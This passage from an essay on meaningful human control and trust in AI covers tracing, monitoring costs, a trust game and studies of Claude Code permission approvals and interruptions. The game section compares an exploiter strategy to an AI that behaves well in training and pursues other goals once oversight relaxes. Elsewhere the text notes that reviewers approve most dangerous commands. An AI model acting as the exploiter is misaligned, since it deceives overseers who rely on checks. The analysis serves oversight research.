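Tracing connects what a system does to a person's understanding. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but his responsibility traces back to the moment he chose to drink. For a machine, at least one person who designs or uses it must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

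At least one person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well and together they have all the necessary knowledge. The same could easily happen in a claims office if the developer knows that the agent handles water damage poorly but the manager responsible for the refusals does not.

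The condition doesn't require anybody to intervene at the last moment. Airliners, for example, have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these in a split-second emergency. Before any emergency, pilots should check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should give them a system they can check.

### Four properties and a hiring system

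Tracking and tracing are hard to build from, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned them into four properties that engineers could aim for. Engineers, philosophers and designers came up with the properties by brainstorming, and the paper doesn't show that systems with them do better. One of the paper's two examples is an imagined hiring system. Candidates record video answers to set questions. An AI agent trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews then scores the candidates' faces, words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. The employer sets a pass mark. Candidates never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation of them.

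The first property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive, and Cavalcante Siebert's team would add what the system ought and ought not to do. In hiring, an employer might want to reduce discrimination, while candidates may want a say in how they present themselves. Someone has to write these reasons down, settle conflicts between them and keep the AI within the resulting limits.

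People and the AI also need *compatible representations* of the task. Here the mismatch is in what "competence" means. A manager may want creative staff, while the system has learned what correlated with good reviews among the firm's current employees.

Next, the people responsible need enough *authority* to meet their responsibilities and enough *ability* to exercise that authority. The employer has full authority over the pass mark and the final choice, but a manager who only signs off the AI's list lacks the ability to use that authority well. The candidates can't even respond to a score.

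Finally, *explicit links* should connect what the AI does to what people decided. Whoever sets the pass mark should be aware, when setting it, that she is responsible for its effects. If a rejected candidate later complains, the firm should be able to trace the rejection to the human decisions that led to it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each of the four properties necessary, but all four together may not be sufficient, and the paper gives no threshold for how much of each is enough. The hiring case still counts against the crude view that control just means getting the outcomes one wants. The employer is pleased with the system because it needs fewer staff for screening, and it believes the AI is less biased than people. It cannot check this belief because it never meets the good candidates the system rejects. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the employer controls its screening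 costs, but the loop that should serve its diversity goal has no sensor.

### Delegating to gain control

On the outcome view, handing over work can leave a person with more control. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) observes that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that it is taking control away. Chin and colleagues compare handing over work to a shepherd's use of a dog, which lets him move the flock even though he can't direct each sheep.

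Suppose a storm brings 3,000 claims, and the insurer wants to answer every claimant within five working days. Five handlers who each settle 40 claims a day need 15 days, so only 1,000 claimants get an answer in time. If the agent decides all the claims on the first day and refuses 400, the same handlers can reread every refusal in two days and correct the bad ones before any letter goes out. The paradox mostly disappears once we specify which outcomes the handlers control. They have given up control over individual approvals, some of which will be wrong and cost money, and gained control over delays and wrongful refusals.

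The gain depends on the terms of the handover. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares delegation to an AI agent with a power of attorney, which is in writing, names a person, sets limits and allows the owner to take it back. It concludes that control handed to agents today has none of these features, which is too sweeping, since a claims manager who decides which cases his agent may settle has set a limit. But being able to take control back is essential. If the insurer dismisses its handlers and can't go back to using them, it has gained control over this storm's claims but can't change its mind about the handover later.

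More control isn't always better. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who questions the common assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not, with slavery as the extreme case, so control over some kinds of AI might also be objectionable. This argument has little force against a manager who wants to control software that reads receipts. It would have much more if an AI system were a person, or if people made one so humanlike that controlling it looked like controlling a person. Neither version of the outcome view settles whether control is good, because under both versions someone can have full control and still be acting wrongly.

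### The passenger and the autopilot

A woman gets into a driverless taxi, asks for the airport and falls asleep. The autopilot has an excellent record, and she wakes up at the terminal. Was she in control of the taxi, or did it only take her where she wanted to go?

Chin and colleagues' definition implies that she controlled whether she reached the airport, because she set an attainable goal and picked a system that reliably achieves it. She did this without controlling the lane changes, just as a delivery company gets its parcels delivered without controlling how its drivers steer. Chin and colleagues say explicitly that someone can be in control of one goal and not of another, even when the second is a step towards the first.

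Her small son, in the back seat, also wants to go to the airport, and he gets there too. If outcomes were all that mattered, he would have as much control as his mother, which is absurd. The clause about foregone conclusions seems to rule out his control, since he would have arrived whatever he did. But it may rule out his mother's as well. Once the doors have closed, she needs to do nothing more, and Chin and colleagues count a goal that someone reliably achieves through inaction as a foregone conclusion. They also require "someone or something" to be acting, but this doesn't distinguish the two passengers, because the taxi is acting for both.

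Their requirement that people be able to reset their goals gives a better answer. Suppose the mother hears halfway that the flight is cancelled and tells the taxi to go home. If it turns round, she controls where she is going. If it drives on, she doesn't, and its route had only happened to match her wishes until then. Her son lacks this control because the taxi doesn't change course when he shouts "home".

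The outcome view can't be about outcomes alone, because mother and son have exactly the same journey and differ in what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Tracking is also a condition on what would have happened in other circumstances. The mother meets the psychological definition of control too, since she can act to change where she goes and knows what each instruction would do, so the rival definitions agree about an ordinary taxi ride.

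The answer is more awkward under meaningful human control, which was designed to judge whether the *taxi* is under human control, by people who needn't be in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that automated cars should follow society's traffic rules and not an individual driver's reading of them. If the taxi doesn't speed when its passenger is late, it may be tracking the right reasons, which are the lawmakers'. If an engineer at the taxi company understands what the car can do and accepts that she must answer for it, the tracing condition is also met. The taxi can then be under meaningful human control even though neither passenger has any say. The same is true of a claims agent that follows its insurer's reasons while an honest claimant waits for her money.

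### Where understanding comes back

The sleeping passenger can arrive without knowing anything about how the autopilot works, which seems to support the outcome view. But her arrival still depends on a good deal of knowledge, held by other people or built into the system.

Chin and colleagues place the knowledge in the control loop. They rely on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which they take to mean that a decision-maker must have a good model of whatever it is trying to influence. Without one, it can't work out what its interventions will do. The taxi's software contains much of that model. A manager has to regulate the AI agent, among other things, so he or his staff need a model of the agent that includes when it goes wrong and what would help.

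Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a similar point from control theory, where controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They warn that designers can't build controls that limit a system's failures when the context changes or when nothing constrains what the system may do. They add that an audit of past decisions works only if the auditors can recognise an error.

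Tracing requires a person to have knowledge of the system, but how much is disputed. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, require people to understand how a system makes its decisions and to have effective ways of intervening. This brings meaningful human control close to the three-part definition with responsibility added. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to research and also sets a strict requirement. Under its version, tracing fails if scientists can't understand, by the standards of their discipline, how a system's behaviour unfolds.

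Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves ask for less, only an understanding of the system's capabilities and possible effects. They quote Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general must consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. His list includes its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. The list does not require the general to follow the computation behind each decision.

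This weaker requirement is enough while conditions stay close to the ones people have tested the weapon in. When conditions change, as they did for the manager's two settings during a week of storms, someone may need to know why the weapon works.

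## Trust as reliance with less monitoring

The sleeping taxi passenger tells the car where to go and then stops watching it. On one view, her trust consists in not watching it. If she stayed awake and checked every turn against a map, she would still be relying on the taxi to reach the airport, but she would be trusting it less. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, call this view trust as anti-monitoring. They use "monitoring" to mean what a person does after handing over a task to check whether the system has done it properly.

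### Why trust might begin where control stops

The everyday use of the word "trust" supports this view. If a manager tells a new handler that he trusts her and then rereads all her files, she will conclude that he doesn't trust her.

As Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that people trust so that they don't have to work out every way an interaction could end. People also delegate to save effort. If an insurer's handler takes as long to check an AI agent's decision as to make it herself, the insurer saves labour only on the decisions that nobody checks, and those are the ones where a mistake can do harm. This fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. A handler who is sure to catch every mistake before a letter goes out isn't vulnerable to the agent's mistakes, so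 she doesn't need to trust it.

Ferrario and Loi also cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures against trying to rebuild public trust with ever tighter institutional controls. On their reading, imposing such controls shows a lack of trust.

### When an explanation should lead to less checking

People can have bad reasons to stop monitoring a system, so Ferrario and Loi distinguish three kinds of trust. A person has *simple trust* if she relies on a system without monitoring it and has no belief about whether it is trustworthy. She has *reflective trust* if she believes it is trustworthy but keeps monitoring it. She has *paradigmatic trust* if she believes it is trustworthy and relies on it without monitoring it. Ideally, she has good grounds for this belief, the system's actual trustworthiness caused it, and it is her reason for monitoring less. Ferrario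 and Loi illustrate the combinations with four physicians who use a diagnostic AI.

| | Checks the AI little | Checks the AI a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a well-founded belief that it is trustworthy | The trained physician, who knows its error patterns: paradigmatic trust | The careful physician, who thinks it works well under supervision: reflective trust |
| Has no such belief | The enthusiast, who likes the interface: simple or ill-founded trust | The newcomer, who has never used it: little or no trust |

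Many researchers hope that explanations will make people trust AI. On this account, an explanation fosters trust only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads the person to monitor less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations help the physician justify that belief or monitor less. Tests on many varied cases show how reliable a system is, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs, and a physician who studies an explanation is still monitoring the AI.

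They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion. He hesitates to overrule it because, on average, it is more accurate than physicians with his experience. An explanation tool then shows that the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI's prediction lie far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation was useful, even though it led him to trust the AI less in this case.

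His patient, by contrast, depends on the physician and the AI together, and this pair makes fewer mistakes if the physician can tell when to doubt the AI. Explanations can therefore give the public a reason to trust medical AI even if they give physicians none. Ferrario and Loi accept the odd-sounding consequence that the public can trust AI only if it can trust users not to trust AI completely.

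The argument is convincing for explanations that people read one case at a time, but weaker for explanations that teach someone where a system tends to fail. A claims handler who learned from these that the agent errs mainly when outage records arrive late would have good reason to check less for the rest of the year. Only experiments can show whether explanations teach people such patterns.

### Trust as a measure of efficient reliance

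Monitoring often builds trust, which seems to conflict with defining trust as reliance with less monitoring. A manager who checks every decision in January and finds almost no errors will trust the agent more in February. Ferrario and Loi reply that the checks can't raise the trust the manager had while making them. Ferrario (2026) adds in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that monitoring can give someone reasons to monitor less later. This answers the objection, but it also means that much of the evidence for the later trust came from control.

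Ferrario's larger aim is to avoid a long philosophical dispute. Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, such as an expectation of goodwill, and some infer that people can rely on AI but never trust it. Ferrario starts from reliance. He thinks people expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate (they use its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones), efficient (they don't waste time or effort) and calibrated (it rests on what the system can really do). He treats trust as a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is. On this account, any reliance involves some trust, though perhaps very little.

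Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 in X-ray images. Like his colleagues, Bob accepts the AI's correct predictions and rejects its wrong ones. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He gets the same results with much more effort, so he trusts the AI less than they do. Ferrario takes this idea from earlier philosophers, including Annette Baier, for whom trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

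Suppose Bob comes to understand the AI well, but hospital rules still require him to make a series of checks. If monitoring were the only measure of trust, his could never rise. Ferrario therefore lets trust also grow through greater confidence that the system will succeed. This sensibly distinguishes Bob from a colleague who makes the same checks because he doubts the AI. It also makes the view somewhat less simple, because an observer who wants to know how much Bob trusts the AI must find out what he believes as well as count his checks. Ferrario concedes that the account still needs a theory of how people form this confidence, and that nobody has tested it systematically.

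### Control as a complement to trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, had already argued that control is opposed only to strict trust, which is trust in the other party's own competence and willingness to do the job. But to rely on someone, a person needs enough *global trust*, or overall confidence in the arrangement. Controls and guarantees can make up the difference when strict trust falls short.

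Suppose a manager expects the claims agent to get 3% of its decisions wrong but will use it only if no more than 1% of decisions reach claimants with an error. His strict trust in the agent isn't enough. If he adds reviewers who catch two of every three errors, the rate falls to 1% and he can use the agent. But he now has to trust the reviewers too, because if they grow careless and catch only one error in three, 2% of decisions will go out wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue more generally that control requires trust in the controls, in whoever operates them and sometimes in an authority behind them.

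They distinguish two kinds of control by purpose. "Pushing or influencing control" aims to prevent mistakes and violations, as when a handler takes more care because she knows that someone will read her files. Control for safety, correction or adjustment aims to prevent damage after a mistake, as an appeals desk does.

Control can increase strict trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. It can also make them less reliable, as when the cap on overturned decisions makes a good handler less reliable. An AI agent may not have any willingness that control could increase, but its developer can use the errors that reviewers find to improve the agent.

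The anti-monitoring view applies Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim about strict trust to all trust. Most organisations deciding whether to use an AI agent are asking about global trust, so good controls are a reason to use it. Organisational researchers also disagree about whether control replaces or supports trust in people.

### A game in which checking is costly

Perret and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when it is worthwhile to stop checking what a partner does. Pairs of players play about 50 rounds, and in each round both choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. Most such models assume that players lose no points by learning what their partner did, but here they lose some, usually 0.25. Similarly, a shopper has to spend time checking whether the goods she ordered are genuine.

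The model includes five strategies:

- One player always cooperates and another always defects, and neither ever checks.
- A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first, then copies the partner's last move, and so has to check every round.
- A trust-based cooperator plays tit-for-tat until the partner has built up a good record, usually after three rounds. She then cooperates and checks only one round in four on average. If she catches a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat for good.
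- An exploiter cooperates until the partner begins to trust, then defects.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each spend 12.5 points on checks, while two trust-based cooperators each make about 15 checks and spend 3.7 points. But checking less often lets an exploiter defect about four times before the first check. If the trusting player checked only one round in 25, the exploiter could defect about 21 times before being checked.

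The population has 100 players, who tend to copy strategies that earn more. Perret and colleagues tried different games by changing the payoffs for defecting and for being exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains by defecting whatever the partner does, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy at intermediate monitoring costs. Adding the two trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every monitoring cost studied, even though one of them was the exploiter. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best as long as the partner does too, adding the trust-based strategies made little difference, because players who always cooperated did well and had no monitoring costs.

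When players sometimes defected by mistake, however, trust-based strategies increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt too. One mistake can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other, whereas a trusting player misses most mistakes and keeps cooperating.

Perret and colleagues fixed the amount of checking in advance and gave players no way to rebuild lost trust. They compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once people relax their oversight. One limit of the result is that a player in the model loses no more in the worst round than she gains from a round of cooperation, so she can withstand four bad rounds before a check. An AI agent with access to a company's bank account could do far more damage in a single round.

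The model's builders don't count reduced monitoring alone as trust. The player who always cooperates checks least, but they don't consider her trusting, because she would behave the same way towards a known cheat.

### What a check is worth

The same trade-off appears in the claims office when the agent never cheats and only makes errors. Suppose the developer has reduced the agent's error rate to 1% of decisions. Each check costs 4 euros of a handler's time and catches any error, and each missed error costs 200 euros.

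| What the office checks | Cost of checks per decision | Cost of missed errors per decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A random tenth | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| A tenth flagged as risky | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

If the office can't tell which decisions are more likely to be wrong, it does best to check none of them, because a check costs 4 euros and saves only 2 on average. But suppose the handlers can flag a tenth of the decisions, and the agent is wrong in 8.2% of those and 0.2% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 1%. A check saves more than it costs when the chance of an error is above 4/200, or 2%. Checking a flagged decision saves 16.40 euros on average, while checking an unflagged one would save 0.40. The office should therefore check only the flagged decisions, which lowers the average cost per decision to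 0.76 euros.

People who can predict where a system will make errors can therefore trust it case by case. In the anti-monitoring sense, the handlers trust the agent with nine decisions in ten but not the tenth. Their trust has what Lee and See call high functional specificity.

But the flag has to stay accurate. If an update from the developer made the agent wrong in 5% of the unflagged decisions, the cost would rise from 0.76 to 9.40 euros per decision, and an office that never checked those decisions wouldn't find out until people complained. If the handlers also checked one in a hundred of the unflagged decisions, they would make 90 extra checks in every 10,000 decisions, which would raise the cost before the update from 0.76 to about 0.79 euros per decision. After the update, those 90 checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one error, compared with about 16% before it. The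 cheapest sensible policy therefore includes a little monitoring even where trust is high.

The example also assumes that checks work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Once per session, they saw a request to run a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing such requests, but the result is still far from a check that catches everything.

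If claims handlers caught only 13.6% of errors, checking every decision would cost 5.73 euros per decision. Checking only the flagged tenth would cost 2.18 euros, slightly more than checking nothing. Handlers would have to catch at least a quarter of the errors in the flagged decisions to make those checks worthwhile. An office with poor reviewers would save money by dismissing them, and an outsider could mistake this for trust in the agent. Ferrario and Loi avoid that mistake by requiring that trust include a belief, because the office would have stopped checking without thinking any better of the agent.

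Anthropic's alternative, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the automated check would still let 11% through. Users who switch to the automated check monitor less themselves because a program does it for them. They have replaced one control with another that they must trust, as Castelfranchi and Falcone would expect.

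### High ratings and continued checking

If trust means checking less, people who say they trust an AI system should tend not to check its output. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) examines this in a study of 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer science and engineering students. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities, answered a question about the order of events and then saw an answer that seemed to come from an AI. The researchers had supplied the correct answer in some cases and planted errors in others. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the output, or delegate fully.

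| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 51 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 42% |

Chiatti and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust, which covers 217 trials. In 172 of these (79.3%), participants kept control by rejecting or verifying. The anti-monitoring view is about how people rely on a system, not whether they do, so the 26 rejections don't test it. In the other 191 high-trust trials, participants would have used the AI, but they still chose to verify in 146 (76%).

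Trust ratings and delegation choices did rise together. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. However, participants were only stating their intentions for a task that never took place. Verifying took them no time or effort and delegating saved them none, so the study left out the main reason the anti-monitoring view gives for trusting.

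Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes usage records from Claude Code and other agents. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

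Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs attention. The technology news site The Decoder calls the rise in interruptions slight. The records don't show how closely anyone was watching, since a user who doesn't interrupt may be reading every line or not watching at all. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake, either. Users stopped the agent to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because it was slow or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

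Automatic approval may not even reduce monitoring much. In its later report on automated checks, Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but a user who approves them out of habit is already relying on the agent without checking it, so automatic approval only saves her the clicks. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted to them. They seem to have saved their attention for the decisions that shaped the rest of the work, much as the claims handlers save theirs for flagged cases.

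### Whether the findings count against the view

Ferrario and Loi's account can accommodate the 79.3% finding. A student who rates an AI highly and still wants to verify its output resembles their careful physician, who has reflective trust without paradigmatic trust. Her rating records her opinion of the system, while the anti-monitoring view concerns whether she relies on it without checking its output. On this account, the finding shows only that ratings don't measure trust in the anti-monitoring sense.

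The answer is fair, but if checking lowers trust by definition, the view cannot be refuted by evidence that people check systems they say they trust. The view looks doubtful as an account of what people mean by "trust", since the students evidently saw nothing odd in trusting an AI and planning to verify its work.

The view also includes a testable claim, that people check less *because* they believe a system is trustworthy. Full delegation rose from 2% of trials at a rating of 2 to 42% at a rating of 4, which supports the claim weakly because the choices were hypothetical. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which one player invested money with another and had to pay to learn what the other had done with it. Investors monitored less when the information cost more, and also in later rounds, as the trust-based cooperator does.

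People can also check less for reasons other than trust. In the Milan study, participants became more willing to delegate with each task, but their trust ratings showed no such trend. They may have grown used to the AI or become tired.

A better test would let people pay to verify an AI's advice, as Perret and colleagues propose, and would also ask them how reliable they think the AI is. If people came to rate the AI as more reliable but still paid for just as many checks, that would be strong evidence against the claim that trust works by reducing monitoring.

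## Control as a basis for trust

Even if trusting a system means checking it less, a person needs a good reason to do so. On the opposing view, control provides that reason, and people can have calibrated rather than blind trust only in systems they can understand, predict and influence.

### Why trust might depend on control

Calibrated trust has to change when the system changes. Suppose the developer updates the claims agent and it begins to misread a common kind of receipt. The handler should trust it less, but she will do so only if she can see what the agent is doing and had expected something else. She also needs enough influence to protect claimants by keeping such claims away from the agent. Without it, she would still have to send out the agent's refusals despite trusting it less.

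Influence also helps people gather evidence about whether to trust a system. Lee and See note that if a system highlights possible targets on a screen, a person can judge it without relying on it, because she can look at the same picture herself. But an operator can see how well an automatic pump controller works only while it is running the pump. If she loses trust in it and takes over by hand, she won't see that engineers have since repaired it. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust doesn't fully recover when a system improves. An operator who can hand the pump back to the controller for a few minutes can check whether it now works better.

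Too much trust can also cut off evidence. People may watch a system less once they trust it, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. If 5% of the agent's refusals are wrong and the handler reads only ten a week, she has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes in a given week. She could easily take that as a sign that the agent has improved.

Some experiments that Lee and See review suggest that people's trust depends partly on whether they can manage a system's faults. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. When a fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood and learned to work around it. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. These results make sense if trust depends on control, because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers ten litres a minute too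 many by setting it ten litres lower. The evidence is mixed, though. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) repeated one of the classic experiments and found that faults of any type had relatively little effect on trust.

### Muir's three stages

That classic experiment tested a theory by Muir, who in 1994 adapted an account of trust between people, mainly romantic partners, to machines. She expected trust in a machine to grow in three stages:

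- *Predictability* is the consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation. After a month, the handler knows that the agent refuses every claim without a receipt.
- *Dependability* is how far people can rely on the machine as a whole. After six months, she thinks of it as a sound system and no longer as a list of habits.
- *Faith* is the expectation that it will perform well in future situations that its record doesn't cover. When the insurer starts to cover electric bicycles, she expects the agent to cope.

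If Muir were right, trust would begin with prediction, one of the three parts of control, and everything later would build on it.

Muir and Moray tested the theory in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. In Jieun Lee's version of the task, milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as output, cooler milk went round again and hotter milk went to waste. Muir and Moray's participants could run the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. They rated the controller's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust in it. The researchers then calculated which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust at each point.

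Muir and Moray found the reverse of the expected order, with faith first, then dependability, then predictability. Jieun Lee repeated the task with 12 male students and later with a group of engineering students, and also tested drivers in a simulated car. In her experiments, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. But faith was the best predictor among participants who felt they understood all the parts of the plant.

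Lee and See had already argued against fixed stages, holding that trust follows whatever information people have. Muir and Moray's operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of it work, so they had grounds for faith in it before they had grounds for predicting what it would do. New users of other systems are in the same position. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* describes how people form a first level of trust in self-driving cars from what others tell them, before they have used one.

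These experiments are evidence against the order Muir proposed, but not against the claim that good trust needs control. They show which ratings correlate, and a participant's early faith in the pump may have had little basis. A handler who trusts the agent on her first day because she liked the brochure isn't yet trusting it well, even if it turns out to deserve her trust.

### Performance, process and purpose

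Lee and See replace the stages with information about a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance includes the system's current and past behavior. Process includes whether its methods suit the present situation, and purpose includes whether people are using it as its designers intended. For example, if an insurer uses an agent built for spoiled-food claims to judge burst-pipe claims, the agent's performance figures may be excellent but measure the wrong task.

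People can infer one kind of information from another. If the agent's errors rise whenever outage records arrive late, the handler can infer that it depends on those records. If she knows that the developer built it mainly to stop fraud, she can expect it to treat untidy claims as suspect. Lee and See report that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one is fragile. A handler who knows only the agent's success rate has no other basis for trusting it when that rate drops.

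Both lists resemble the three parts of control, but not closely.

| Muir's stages | Lee and See's information | Nearest part of control | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Performance | Prediction | A track record may not show what the system will do if someone intervenes |
| Dependability | Process | Comprehension | Long experience can make a system seem dependable to someone who doesn't know how it works |
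| Faith | Purpose | Comprehension, in part | Faith goes beyond the evidence, and knowing what a system is for doesn't show that it will succeed |
| None | None | Influence | Both lists describe the system, while influence depends on what the person can do |

The most serious gap is that influence has no counterpart. Suppose two handlers have the same information about the agent, but only one can reverse its decisions. If trust is an expectation about how well the agent will perform, they should trust it equally. Influence would then affect trust only by helping people gather evidence, as it does for the pump operator.

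Influence over an agent changes how much it makes sense to depend on it. Suppose that letting the agent settle a claim saves 10 euros of a handler's time, and that each wrong decision costs 200 euros if nobody corrects it. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent is wrong less than 5% of the time. If the handler can spot and reverse every error the next day for 40 euros, the limit rises to 25%. If she spots only half the errors, each one costs 120 euros on average and the limit is about 8%. Her influence lets her sensibly depend on a less reliable agent, provided she can also recognise its mistakes, but it doesn't make the agent itself more reliable.

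Whether this extra willingness to depend on the agent counts as trust is a matter of definition. If the handler delegates only because she can undo any damage, she isn't trusting the agent in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because they define trust as independent of any ability to control the other party.

### A decision that people can revise

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, two of the engineers behind coactive design, include influence in their account of trust from the start. In a 2021 chapter, they treat trust as a decision to enter a specific risky relationship. Observability, predictability and directability let people keep adjusting that decision. A handler therefore decides whether to rely on the agent for a particular task, under particular conditions and with the available ways to back out, rather than settling once and for all whether it is trustworthy.

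Coactive design has a method for working out what such a decision requires, called interdependence analysis. Designers divide the work into tasks and ask who can do each one, who could help, and what the partners must see, foresee and be able to change for the help to work. Verhagen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, describe a scale that runs from complete independence to required interdependence, where neither partner can do a task competently alone but they can do it together. They consider these relationships critical to trust between people and machines. For the claims office, an analysis might look like this:

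| Task | What the agent can do alone | What the handler can add | What she needs for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the policy limit | Does it reliably | Almost nothing | An occasional check |
| Compare the claim with outage records | Does it well unless the records are late | A call to the power company | The age of the records on her screen, and a way to hold refusals |
| Decide whether a pipe leaked suddenly | Often gets it wrong | Her own judgement of the photographs | Advance notice of doubtful cases, and a way to take them over |
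| Assess a ceiling that the photographs don't show | Can't do it | A visit, if the agent has worked out which damage is in dispute | A list of the open questions, and a way to enter what she finds |

How far the handler can trust the agent depends on the task and the conditions. She can leave policy limits to it entirely. She can also rely on it to handle the outage records in an ordinary week, because her screen shows how old the records are and she can see when they fall behind. In a storm, she holds the agent's refusals until the records catch up. If her screen didn't show the age of the records, she would probably learn of the problem from complaints, weeks after she should have stopped relying on the agent.

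The handler still saves time only if she rarely uses most of these controls. She then relies on the agent with little monitoring, which is trust in Ferrario and Loi's anti-monitoring sense, and having the controls makes it safe for her to do so.

### Why information may not be enough

Suppose the developer follows all of Lee and See's recommendations and gives the handler, for each claim, the agent's success rate on similar cases, its reasons, its sources and a note on its intended use. By the eightieth claim of the day, she has stopped reading them. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee warn that too much information can tire people's judgement and lead them to hand over both the work and the feeling of responsibility for it. They also argue that some decisions stay uncertain however well the partners inform each other.

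Chiou and Lee think that lasting trust also depends on *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They propose five criteria for a responsive machine:

- *Ability*: it has the resources for its task and gives timely warning when it lacks them.
- *Human-centred*: it anticipates the person's needs and acts when she has missed a signal.
- *Collaboration*: the division of work is clear, and the machine takes the initiative when that is appropriate.
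- *Contextualization*: it detects changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- *Prioritization*: it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person working with it.

A fast answer can fail this test if it comes at a bad time, such as when the agent interrupts the handler with a correct warning while she is on the phone to a distressed claimant.

The criteria are still tentative. Chiou and Lee's team listed 15 issues that it thought could affect trust, grouped them under the five headings and then looked for support in earlier research. The search returned 2,981 titles, and the team chose 315 for full review. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for each criterion, but they had not yet turned the criteria into a scoring tool or tested one on people. Their work doesn't show how much responsivity adds to trust beyond reliability and good information.

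The objection is stronger against Lee and See's list than against Johnson and Bradshaw's, which includes directability. Directability already requires the machine to respond to the person, and coactive design also requires it to be able to observe and predict her. Responsivity adds that the machine should sometimes act before she asks. This may help a tired handler, but it can also make the machine harder to predict, because its behaviour then depends on its estimate of what she needs.

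A responsive agent could also win more trust than it deserves. If it learned that the handler dislikes refusing elderly claimants, it might begin to approve their doubtful claims. She would find it pleasant to work with, but the insurer would pay for those claims. The prioritization criterion is meant to prevent this by putting shared goals first, but the handler still needs to predict when the agent will set her wishes aside. Chiou and Lee accept that complete control is impossible in open-ended work, and they offer responsivity as a way of dealing with what people can't foresee.

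### Substitutes or complements?

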